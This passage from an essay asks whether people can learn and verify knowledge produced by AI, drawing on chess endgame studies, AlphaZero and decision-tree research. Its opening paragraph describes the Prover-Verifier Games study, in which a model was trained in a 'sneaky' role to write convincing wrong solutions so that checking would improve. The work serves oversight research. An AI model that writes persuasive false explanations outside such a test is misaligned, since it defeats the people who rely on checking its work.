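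Developers can also train models to write for readers who check their work. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. The researchers then rewarded it for solutions that a smaller model could verify, while also training it to play a "sneaky" role and write convincing wrong ones. People with limited time got better at judging the honest solutions, although the model lost some accuracy. Engineers could test themselves by having a model mix false explanations in with true ones, and a team that cannot pick out the false ones should not rely on its judgement of the rest.

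A school mathematics problem fits on a page, but nobody has shown that people can check an AI's explanation of a large system faster than the system changes.

### What made knowledge teachable

The knowledge that was easiest to teach could be expressed in a few ideas close to what the learners already knew. Pelrine knew how to surround a group of stones, and the students of the bishop and knight ending knew what it means to drive a king into a corner. Roycroft knew even more beforehand but received only moves. He had to find the ideas himself among tens of millions of positions, with nothing to direct him to the instructive ones. Guid's program did much of that selection for its expert, as AlphaZero's filters did for the grandmasters.

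Difficult knowledge also became easier when someone divided it into parts. Quinlan's experts could not read one large decision tree, but Shapiro's could read several small, named ones. People can understand a processor for the same reason. If a system designed by AI has no such parts, people may have to settle for an approximate account, like Nunn's advice on chess endings, which helps in most positions and fails in a few. An approximate account may be enough to operate a power grid on most days, but not to repair a fault that the account doesn't cover.

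These experiments give the strong form little support. In most of them, people learned something no person had known before, sometimes within a few hours. The long tablebase wins are the best candidates for knowledge that people cannot acquire, and they may have no explanation shorter than the moves. But few people have had a reason to spend years on them, and researchers have hardly begun to use modern AI to look for explanations.

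The results are less reassuring about how quickly people can learn, because the learners could take their time and the rules of the game stayed fixed. The learners also knew a great deal already. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human chess knowledge could go beyond it. Engineers whose skills had lapsed would start with much less knowledge.
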